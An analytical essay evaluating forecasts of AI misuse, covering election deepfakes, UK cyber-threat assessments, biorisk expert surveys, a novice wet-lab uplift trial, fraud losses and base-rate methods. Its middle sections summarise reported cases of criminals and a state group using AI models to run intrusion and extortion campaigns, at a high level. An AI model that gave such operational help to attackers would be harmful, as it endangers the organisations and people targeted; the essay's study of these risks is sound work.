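In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk the world faced, and warned that AI was amplifying content that "could destabilize societies". More than 60 countries were due to vote that year. Most warnings of this kind used "could", so no outcome can prove them wrong. Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?*, debated a bolder claim. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting faked images, wrote that AI misinformation "will definitely impact the 2024 election", but that nobody knew by how much. This prediction can't be tested either, because a change of ten votes would satisfy it and no method could detect a change that small.

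The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* reviews every case on WIRED's public list of known uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world. Two researchers noted the purpose of each case and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the cases involved no intent to deceive. In the deceptive cases, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI, according to the passage Schneier quotes in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. The researchers concluded that the demand for misinformation mattered more than the supply.

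The best-known American case fits this account. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a fake President Biden voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. According to PolitiFact, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. An impressionist would have cost more, but hardly enough to deter a political consultant. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI also didn't drive the two big falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

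The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reached similar conclusions in Europe. It counted 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the European Parliament and French elections combined, and found no evidence that any of them changed an election result.

These scores call for some caution, partly because the Knight study came from researchers who were marking their own forecast that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse". The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argued that people had overestimated AI's influence on results, so its researchers would also be marking their own forecast. WIRED's list includes only fakes that somebody noticed, and those sent in private groups are easy to miss. Vote counts also don't measure every kind of harm. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who tracks deepfakes, told PolitiFact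 that they had seemed quite effective at stirring hostility between the parties.

Even so, forecasters had warned of something much larger than a bad-tempered campaign. They correctly predicted that anyone would be able to fake a politician cheaply. On all the evidence so far, though, these fakes did not upend the 2024 elections as predicted, because lies that were easy to produce were already plentiful and voters were hard to persuade.

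### Britain's assessments of AI and hacking

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a fixed set of terms to express probabilities in its forecasts. "Unlikely" means about 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" at least 95%. Its January 2024 report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, used these terms to forecast the following two years. The Brier scores in the table use the midpoint of each range, or 95% for "almost certain".

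| Judgement in January 2024 | Stated likelihood | Evidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Almost certain | Serious attacks rose, but AI's share is unknown | 0.003 if true, 0.90 if false |
| Criminals' use of AI would add to the ransomware threat | Likely | Gangs used AI, to unknown effect | 0.12 if true, 0.42 if false |
| Criminals or states would achieve the more advanced uses before 2025 | Unlikely | No public case | 0.09 |
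| Sophisticated uses would stay with groups that had data, skill and money | Highly likely | Held in 2024, doubtful by late 2025 | 0.02 if true, 0.72 if false |

Only the third judgement can be scored definitively, because it is about capability and has a clear date. The headline judgement is about harm, and scoring it would require knowing how many attacks there would have been without AI. Serious attacks on Britain did increase, with the NCSC dealing with 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But one of the costliest attacks, on the retailer Marks & Spencer, began when intruders impersonated a worker, a method criminals used long before AI. In its annual review, the NCSC (2024) had already presented the forecast as a finding, stating that criminals were using AI "to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", but it gave no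 figure that an outsider could check.

*AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security firm Flashpoint counted 6,256 ransomware victims in the first half of 2026, up 45% on a year earlier. Flashpoint attributes the growth to automation, cheaper access to victims' networks and the rental of ready-made ransomware, so AI is only one possible cause. The firm also found that fewer victims were paying, so a forecast that was right about the rise in attacks may still turn out wrong if it also predicted more money for the gangs.

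Unlike most forecasters, the NCSC estimated AI's benefit separately for different offenders and tasks. It expected the least skilled offenders to gain most at tricking people, and to gain nothing at moving through a network once inside. The second estimate now looks too low. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its AI model Claude to break into and extort at least 17 organisations, including health and emergency services. The criminal had used Claude at almost every stage, and some demands exceeded $500,000. It is unclear how skilled the criminal was, so the case doesn't prove that a novice could have done it.

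The next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely in that period because skilled people would have to stay involved. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case that came close. It said a Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work and people stepping in for a few decisions. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding didn't work.

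In 2026 such cases spread beyond states. *AI crosses from assistant to operator in cyberattacks* (Davison, 2026) summarises a report by the security firm Check Point on one operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies with two commercial AI tools. The AI carried out 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. The case counts against another NCSC judgement, that in the near term only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

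A person still directed both campaigns, so on a strict reading the NCSC has not yet been proved wrong about full automation. With "unlikely" read as 30%, its forecast will score 0.09 if it proves right and 0.49 if it proves wrong. It is unclear when the forecast comes due, because "to 2027" could mean January or December 2027. The NCSC also doesn't define "advanced". The same document sensibly warned that "Technical surprise is likely", but that warning could excuse almost any missed forecast.

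Trend Micro made a bolder prediction, that in 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) would find weaknesses, exploit them and make money from them without human input. With under four weeks of the year left, the prediction as worded hasn't come true. The Mexican case is about the closest in the public evidence, and it had a human operator. A lenient judge could still say that autonomous crime was "present in some form", the test that gave Project 2020 its 84%.

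The NCSC correctly forecast that AI would shorten the time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first attacks. That time had already fallen to days when the NCSC made its forecast, and Check Point now puts it at hours. The NCSC also expected that the most important development would "highly likely" be AI that helps to find and exploit software flaws. The case of the PHP flaws of October 2026 supports this forecast, since researchers found a way to exploit those old bugs with AI's help.

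Many people feared harm from those flaws, but by 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation. The rush to install the fix may explain that, so the episode is weak evidence that people overestimate harm, and much better evidence that they had underestimated what AI could do with an old bug.

### What the misuse reports can show

Much of the evidence on criminal use comes from AI developers, who can read what people type into their models. They see misuse that no police force would record, but only what they catch on their own products. They also have mixed motives, since reporting that they banned a hacker both shows that they are vigilant and advertises how capable their model is.

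Through 2025 these reports mostly described familiar crimes done faster. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the people behind them were adding AI to old methods rather than gaining new powers of attack. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to spot scams up to three times as often as to run them. That ratio is a poor measure of harm, because one successful scam can cost more than thousands of people save by asking.

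Criminals' own conversations are a second source. The security firm Sophos searched four criminal forums in 2023 and found fewer than 100 posts about AI chatbots on two of them, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Many of the posters were sceptical. Flashpoint reports more than 22 million "illicit discussions" of AI in the first half of 2026. Interest has surely grown, but the two firms searched different places and counted different things, so their figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate. A discussion may also be an advert, a complaint or a joke.

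A 2025 study by Lancaster University and the Turing Institute was more measured. According to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, criminal use of AI was still at an early stage but was accelerating, particularly in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and child sexual abuse material. Three of these four are forms of deception for money, and only phishing has much to do with hacking, which takes up most of the forecasts.

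### Biology: a skill that came early

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other questions. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The institute then asked participants how their answer would change if AI reached each of 13 levels of ability, and when they expected AI to reach each level.

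The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The model scored 44% on the test, while virologists with internet access had averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. By the following winter, models from three companies were beating the experts, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats.

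This is the clearest case of experts underestimating a capability. They put it more than five years away when it had nearly arrived. The same experts also estimated how much precautions would help. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also guarded their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

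No one will be able to score the harm forecasts in the same way. The lower estimate implies a 99.7% chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic and the higher one implies 98.5%, so a year without one would barely favour either. But we can check whether experts raised their estimates once AI passed the test, as the survey implied they should. A later survey by the same institute, conducted after o3's result, again found a median of 0.3% for 2028. Its 77 participants were a different mix of people and it used a slightly wider definition of the disaster, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that experts may find a capability more alarming when it is hypothetical than once it exists.

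### A trial with 153 novices

A model's high test scores don't show that it can make a beginner competent in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it can in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, and used a harmless stand-in. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best models of the day from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen such requests.

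Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is well within chance. But nine successes are too few to detect a moderate effect. Given the margin of error, the success rate with AI could be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. On growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often got technical details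 wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared those predictions with the results.

| Share of novices completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
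|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All the groups' forecasts were too high, and the virologists' were furthest off. Parry and colleagues take this as a tentative sign that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field, though with groups this small the differences could be chance. The last column, which divides one median by the other to show how much each group expected AI to help, suggests that the virologists misjudged novices more than they misjudged AI. They expected novices to do far better than they did, even without AI, but their ratio of 1.3 was the closest to the result and nearly matches the pooled estimate of 1.4.

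Within a year, experts had greatly underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much it would help beginners. Both errors were possible because the tests measured only what the model knows, while success in the trial also depended on whether a beginner could ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and use a pipette. We can't infer from the trial how much AI helps people with training, and the models it used are now more than a year old. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected a 7% success rate in the AI group if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

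### Fraud losses and cloned voices

In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte projected that AI could help push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. It described this as growth of 32% a year, though that rate would give about $37 billion. Deloitte's 2023 figure is close to the $12.5 billion in losses that Americans reported to the FBI for that year, so the FBI's totals are a fair way to check the projection. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI reported $20.9 billion.

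The projection is therefore nearly on course, though losses would now have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion, and growth over the last two years averaged 29%. But even a correct total would not show that AI caused the rise. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period. Extending that earlier trend, without considering generative AI, could have predicted at least as much, so Deloitte's forecast has so far shown no skill beyond simple extrapolation. More than half of the 2025 losses involved cryptocurrency, mostly in scams that were growing before chatbots could write a convincing message.

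Forecasters foresaw the criminal use of cloned voices and faces. Brundage and colleagues listed speech synthesis for impersonation among the new threats, and the London workshop ranked faked audio and video first among its 18 crimes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. The London group had expected this kind of fraud to work best against individuals, such as elderly parents who get a call from a supposed child. Criminals do target individuals this way, but the largest known losses have been at companies, where one employee can send millions.

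The forecasts correctly predicted voice-clone scams, but nobody knows whether they were right about how common the scams would be. A victim who thought they heard their daughter on a bad line may not know whether it was a clone, a recording or a stranger crying. In a 2023 survey of 7,000 people by McAfee, which sells protection against scams, one in ten said that a voice-clone scam had targeted them. The survey has the usual problems of asking about rare crimes, and respondents also had to identify a technology by ear.

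### Was capability forecast too low and harm too high?

Taken together, these forecasts give some support to the idea that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what criminals will do with it, but none of them clearly shows both errors. The 2025 biology survey's forecasts of capability were far too low, but its forecasts of harm aren't due until 2028. The election warnings overstated the harm but were right about the technology.

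The claim about capability also needs narrowing, because forecasters underestimated AI that works with text, images, code and exam questions but overestimated machines that have to move around. Brundage and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot carrying a bomb to a minister, and the London workshop judged that attacks with driverless vehicles were highly achievable. AI has since helped hackers break into government agencies, but terrorists who carry out vehicle attacks still do the driving themselves.

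Sexual deepfakes are the strongest case against the claim about harm. By 2019 a Dutch company had found about 14,700 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, but both early lists treated faked video mainly as a danger to politics, trust and bank accounts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 13 AI-made videos of it in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days around New Year 2026. That estimate uses a wide definition that includes people in underwear, and the Foundation's count depends partly on how hard it looks, but neither problem is large enough to explain the growth.

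These images spread so quickly because AI supplied the one thing most offenders had lacked, the skill to fake a picture. Somebody who wanted to humiliate a classmate already had the photograph and the motive. The harm began as soon as the picture was shared, even if nobody believed it, sent money or opened an account. Other misuse requires more than AI supplies. Someone who wants to swing an election still has to persuade voters after making the video, and the novices in the laboratory still had to do the work by hand. Voice-clone fraud lies in between, because a cloned voice can win a victim's trust in seconds but the thief still has to get the money out through a bank.

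Forecasters had the information to see this. By the time the London group met in 2019, sexual deepfakes had been spreading for more than a year, while most of the crimes it ranked higher had hardly begun. But the group tended to rate severe harm to individuals below smaller or vaguer harm to society, and it assumed that a crime against one person could not be repeated on a large scale. People used cheap software to commit this one millions of times, often with a different offender and victim.

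## Choosing a base rate, and deciding whether AI breaks it

Criminals have had capable AI for only a few years, which is too short a time to establish a reliable rate for most kinds of misuse. Forecasters therefore have to borrow a rate from a set of older crimes, called the reference class. Two careful forecasters who choose different reference classes can reach opposite answers.

### One question, several reference classes

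Suppose a bank asks in December 2026 whether the online crime losses that Americans report to the FBI will at least double from 2025 to 2028, now that criminals can hand much of the work to AI. The total for 2025 was $20.9 billion, so the 2028 total would have to reach at least $41.8 billion. Each row of the table takes a growth rate from a different set of past cases and extends it for three years.

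| Reference class | Past record | Implied total for 2028 | Doubles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cyberattacks and online fraud, by loss | Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025 | $55 billion | Yes |
| The same crimes, by number | Complaints to the FBI rose from 288,000 in 2015 to about a million in 2025 | $30 billion | No |
| New consumer technologies | Payment fraud roughly doubled in seven years as people began to shop and bank online | $28 billion | No |
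| Automation of fraud | Reported losses to scam texts rose about fivefold from 2020 to 2024 | $70 billion | Yes |

Every row has a weakness. Much of the growth in losses came from cryptocurrency scams, which may not keep growing at that pace. Counting complaints assumes that the average loss stays the same. Banks usually bore the losses from payment fraud, so they fought it harder than they fight scams. Scam texts started from a very low base, and a small crime can grow fivefold much more easily than a large one. A forecaster who had used email spam as the example of automated fraud would have found a decline after 2010.

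The best class is usually the one in which criminals faced the same obstacle as in the crime being forecast. Scam texts are a fair guide to what AI will do if criminals were short of people to write and send messages, but payment fraud is a better one if they had trouble getting money past a bank. Writing down the class before looking up its rate also helps, because anyone who tries all four can pick the answer they wanted.

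A reference class should also include cases in which nothing happened. Criminologists studied cars and phones because thieves wanted them, so those two products can't show how often a new gadget leads to a crime wave. Project 2020, the Europol-led study, is more useful because its list of expected crimes dates from 2013, before the outcomes were known. Of the 19 crimes on the list, 13 were not yet established, and two of those 13 had taken hold by 2020. That rate, about 15%, is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a newly predicted AI crime will become established within seven years.

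When no single reference class fits, a forecaster can split the question into parts, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does for hacking. It treats each type of attack separately and sets a baseline for attackers who use little or no AI by separately estimating quantities such as the number of attempts per attacker each year and the damage from each success. Each quantity can then have its own reference class. For example, spam may be a good guide to how many attempts automation makes possible, and bank records to how much each success costs.

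Insurers face the same problem. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) argue in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that insurers need to measure exposure and hazard (roughly, what attackers could hit and how likely they are to hit it) as well as analyze past claims. If a company moved all its records to one cloud provider last year, its earlier claims don't reflect the new exposure.

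### Laplace's rule for events that have never happened

If an event has never happened, its past rate is zero, but a forecast of 0% would treat it as impossible. The usual remedy is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After S events in T trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is:

(S + 1) ÷ (T + 2)

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming at the outset that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

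The 2014 survey question on a major cyber attack makes a good test. Start the count in 1991, when Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an electronic Pearl Harbor. By the end of 2013 there had been 23 years without an attack that badly harmed a nation's security, so the chance for 2014 was 1/25, or 4%. If 2014 passed quietly, the chance for 2015 would be 1/26, and so on. The chance that all 11 years from 2014 to 2024 would pass quietly was:

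24/25 × 25/26 × … × 34/35 = 24/35, or about 69%

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 24/35 as the chance of no such attack. The chance of at least one was therefore 1 − 24/35, or about 31%.

Most of the experts disagreed with the rule, with 61% answering yes. Their average probability could have been anywhere from about 31% to 81%. On the fairest reading, no such attack happened, so the rule's Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. This is only weak evidence for the rule, because the lower of two forecasts always scores better when the event doesn't happen.

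The 31% depends on some choices that the formula hides. One is the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who counts this as one quiet decade puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 33%, while a colleague who counts ten quiet years puts it at 48%. To remove the discrepancy, they propose another formula for the chance of no event in the next t years:

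(1 + t/T)^−(S+1)

Here T is the length of the record in years. For the cyber attack question this gives a 32% chance of an attack, so the choice of unit hardly matters with a 23-year record. The starting date matters more. Starting the record in 1998, the year of the first event in Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes, leaves only 16 years without an attack and raises the forecast to 39%.

The assumption that all rates are equally likely matters most. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a variant by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that allows for the possibility that the event never happens. If a forecaster starts with a 10% belief that the attack is impossible, 23 years without one raise that belief to 73%, because such a run is certain if the attack is impossible but has only a 1 in 24 chance under Laplace's assumption. The forecast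 for the next 11 years is then 9%, compared with 31% under Laplace's assumption alone. With a starting belief of 50%, it is about 1%.

Few people would call a devastating cyber attack impossible, so 31% is a defensible starting point. But the record for AI misuse is always short, and Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule gives poor guidance when the record is short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

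### If the early worms count

The survey also counted a loss of tens of billions of dollars as widespread harm. Verisk estimates that the worms Sobig (2003) and Mydoom (2004) each cost more than $35 billion, and that ILOVEYOU (2000) cost $15 billion. If financial loss alone is enough to count, some of the 23 years before the survey did see widespread harm.

| What counts as a qualifying attack | Qualifying years, 1991–2013 | Forecast for 2014–24 |
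|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to a nation's security | None | 31% |
| A loss of $20 billion, accepting only one of the two largest estimates | One | 54% |
| A loss of $20 billion, accepting both | Two | 69% |
| A loss of $10 billion, which adds ILOVEYOU | At least three | 80% or more |

Counting a single disputed worm raises the forecast above 50%, which makes the rule agree with the majority of experts. Whether such an attack occurred also depends on how the question is read. No known attack from 2014 to 2024 cost $20 billion, so with that threshold the 69% forecast scores a poor 0.48. With a $10 billion threshold, NotPetya qualifies if the White House's figure is right, and the 80% forecast scores 0.04.

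The loss figures are too weak to settle whether Sobig and Mydoom should count. In *Surprising stats*, Johansmeyer puts the losses at $65.2 billion for Sobig and $66.6 billion for Mydoom in 2023 dollars, together more than two-fifths of all losses from cyber catastrophes since 1998, but he found almost no information on how such estimates were made. The question is most fairly read as one about national security, so the right count is probably zero. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that both worms should count can take a weighted average: 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 69% = 39%.

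The worms also show that a base rate can stop holding because the harm falls. About 93% of the losses in Johansmeyer's data came between 1998 and 2008, and no event since 2007 has exceeded the average for the whole period. Projecting the 2003 and 2004 rate into the next decade would have badly overestimated the damage. According to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, such events have since become smaller but apparently more frequent, with four from May 2023 to the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which is the best known of the four but was not an attack.

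### Why quiet years say little about the largest losses

A record with no catastrophic attacks rules out only fairly high rates. If the chance of such an attack were 8% a year, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in 35 years. For an attack that would cost $1 trillion, an 8% yearly chance means an expected loss of $80 billion a year, about four times what Americans reported losing to online crime in 2025.

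Heavy-tailed losses make the problem worse, because the rarest events account for much of the expected damage and a few decades of data may contain none of them. Johansmeyer's *Surprising stats* lists 21 events that cost at least $800 million each over 25 years. To estimate the chance of a much larger one, a forecaster has to assume how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. If events ten times as large are ten times as rare, and events keep arriving at the same pace, the chance of at least one trillion-dollar attack in the next 25 years is about 2%. If events have to be a hundred times as large to be ten times as rare, the chance rises to about 45%.

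The flatter curve fits the published figures better. It implies two or three events above $60 billion in the period, while the steep curve implies about 0.3. The list has two, Sobig and Mydoom, so the choice between 2% and 45% depends largely on two estimates that nobody can check. Neither curve can hold for losses of every size, because an attack can't destroy more than exists, but no one knows at what size they stop holding.

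Johansmeyer concludes from the same data that cyber catastrophes are "more bark than bite". That is a fair description of the past 25 years but weak evidence about the worst year of the next hundred. Insurers have tried to make up for the missing evidence with scenarios. In 2023, Lloyd's of London published one in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Johansmeyer objects in *Rewriting History* that such scenarios extrapolate too far from a thin record. This is true, but assuming that the largest loss so far is close to the largest possible is also an extrapolation.

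Near misses add some evidence. In *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks*, the American Academy of Actuaries asks readers to imagine ransomware that had spread slightly faster or had hit the core infrastructure of several industries at once. In 2017 a researcher halted much of the WannaCry outbreak by registering a web address found in its code, and the outbreak would have cost more if nobody had done so. But people can imagine worse versions of any event, and the Academy says estimates can vary tenfold with the assumptions. A forecaster who uses near misses should therefore also list events that luck made worse, such as NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine.

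### The case for keeping the old rates

Many people accept that AI is becoming very capable and still expect crime to change slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general form of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of change in society will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on those abilities. Two of the three had made the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

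This view is easy to extend to crime, although Kapoor and colleagues don't discuss crime when they set it out. A fraud gang is an organisation too. It has to find victims, recruit people who will lend their bank accounts, launder the money and avoid arrest, and a better chatbot removes few of those tasks.

The most direct evidence comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. Beginners had long been able to get ready-made scripts or rent whole services, so a lack of coding skill seldom stopped them. AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. Growth was limited by dull work such as administration, customer management and cashing out, which banks and police try to make harder.

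AI had caught on mainly where criminals already automated heavily and earned little per attempt, as with spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, it brought new problems. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and spam websites lost visitors to Google's AI summaries. From January 2026, many forum members began using Claude, mostly for ordinary programming. Hughes and colleagues describe the benefit as "a new baseline rather than a gold rush", because everyone had the same tools and many users couldn't make money from what they built.

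The study covers the low-level underground and leaves out organised crime and states, which do the most expensive damage. It may also miss profitable new methods, because people who have one have good reason not to post about it. The findings support using old base rates for small-time fraud and petty hacking, but give much less reason to use them for crimes like the theft of $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

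### The case that AI breaks them

Old rates sometimes fail, and ransomware is the clearest example. Young and Yung published a working design for it in 1996, but in the 17 years from 1996 to 2012 it never became a business worth $100 million a year. From that record, Laplace's rule would have given a 22% chance of a $100 million year by the end of 2017. CryptoLocker appeared in 2013, and by 2017 the trade was worth $1 billion a year by one estimate. Cryptocurrency had provided the way to collect money from strangers that ransomware had lacked, so the earlier record was little help in predicting its growth.

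Those who expect AI to cause a similar break think a lack of skill has held back would-be attackers. Only a few people could find a new flaw in well-tested software or attack a cipher, and most of them worked for governments, universities or security firms. If a model can do this work, the number of people able to attempt a serious attack could grow many times over.

Developers' decisions about who may use their models suggest that they take this seriously. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI,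 Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

The strongest evidence comes from cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) notes that anyone can check the HAWK attack in a few hours by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result needs expert scrutiny.

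On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they have restricted access to the findings. Both companies profit from a reputation for powerful models, so their warnings deserve some suspicion. But they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and companies seldom do something so costly for publicity.

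These discoveries show a capability that, as far as anyone knows, criminals don't yet have. Restricting access may keep it from them for a while, though Anthropic and OpenAI note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Most thieves also have little use for it, because they have always got around encryption by tricking the person who holds the password.

Slow institutions can help attackers as well as hinder them. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated the software that depends on it. An attacker with an AI system can act without budget approval or a change committee, but the airport needs both. If Ellis is right, past crime rates could still be a poor guide to future ones even if Kapoor and colleagues are correct about how slowly organisations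 change, because the slow organisations are mostly the victims.

The two sides are partly talking about different crimes. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Breaking into a server is easy to verify, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't, while running a network of money launderers is open-ended. AI is therefore more likely to break the base rate for serious intrusions than the one for profitable fraud, and a forecaster should judge each separately.

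### Observations that would favour each side

An observation helps settle the dispute only if the two sides expect different things. The companies behind the open letter predicted that AI models would carry out more cyber attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but both sides can accept that prediction. The following observations would better distinguish between the two sides.

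| What to watch | If the old rates hold | If AI breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants in major hacking cases | Experienced gangs and state hackers | Many newcomers with no history of hacking |
| Services for sale on criminal forums | Little trade in AI agents that run botnets or cash out | A steady trade, with guides and customer support |
| The price of access to a hacked company network | Roughly stable | A sharp fall while demand holds up |
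| Ransomware attacks and takings | Attacks rise, total payments do not | Both rise together |
| Cryptography | Criminals keep going round it | Criminals forge a signature or read encrypted traffic in a real case |

Early evidence mostly supports using the old base rates. Hughes and colleagues found no market for AI agents that handle the logistics of crime, although they would have expected one by then. Ransomware attacks rose in the first half of 2026, while fewer victims paid.

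Prices will show a change sooner than court records. Cases can take years, so a surge of newcomers in 2026 might not show up among defendants until 2028. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge for faked nude images, which one seller offered at $1 each in 2023, as a rough measure of how well developers' safeguards work. The same idea applies to stolen network access, but a fall in price could also mean that buyers have lost interest, so the number of sales matters too.

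### Averaging the two forecasts

A forecaster doesn't have to choose a side. If w is the probability that AI breaks the old rate, the combined forecast is:

w × (forecast if the rate breaks) + (1 − w) × (forecast if it holds)

If 2026 ends without an attack that badly harms a nation's security, there will have been 36 years without one, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 − 37/42, or 12%, chance of one in the five years from 2027 to 2031. If AI broke this base rate by quadrupling the yearly risk, that risk would rise from 2.6% to 10.5%, and the five-year forecast would rise to 43%. With a 30% chance of such a break, the combined forecast is 0.3 × 43% + 0.7 × 12%, or about 21%. It would be 15% with a 10% chance of a break and 30% with a 60% chance.

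The size of the break matters as much as its probability, and needs its own evidence. If the yearly risk rose twentyfold, the five-year forecast after a break would be 98%, and a 30% chance of that would give a combined forecast of 38%. Some past data remain useful even after a break. Discarding all of them and applying Laplace's rule to an empty record would give an 83% chance within five years of almost anything, including events that AI has nothing to do with.

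There is no good base rate for w. Cryptocurrency broke the old rate for ransomware, and cheap image software broke it for sexual deepfakes. The breaks that some people expected from phone malware and election deepfakes did not happen. But these four cases are famous, and a random sample of new technologies would probably contain a smaller share of breaks. For a crime chosen at random, w should start well below 50%, and it should rise if AI clearly supplies what offenders had lacked.

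Recent data can lead to double counting. The FBI's loss figures for 2025 already include the effect of criminals' use of AI that year. Someone who extends the trend from 2020 to 2025 and then adds a further increase for AI counts part of that effect twice. Taking the base rate from years when criminals made little use of AI reduces this problem, but it means relying on older figures.

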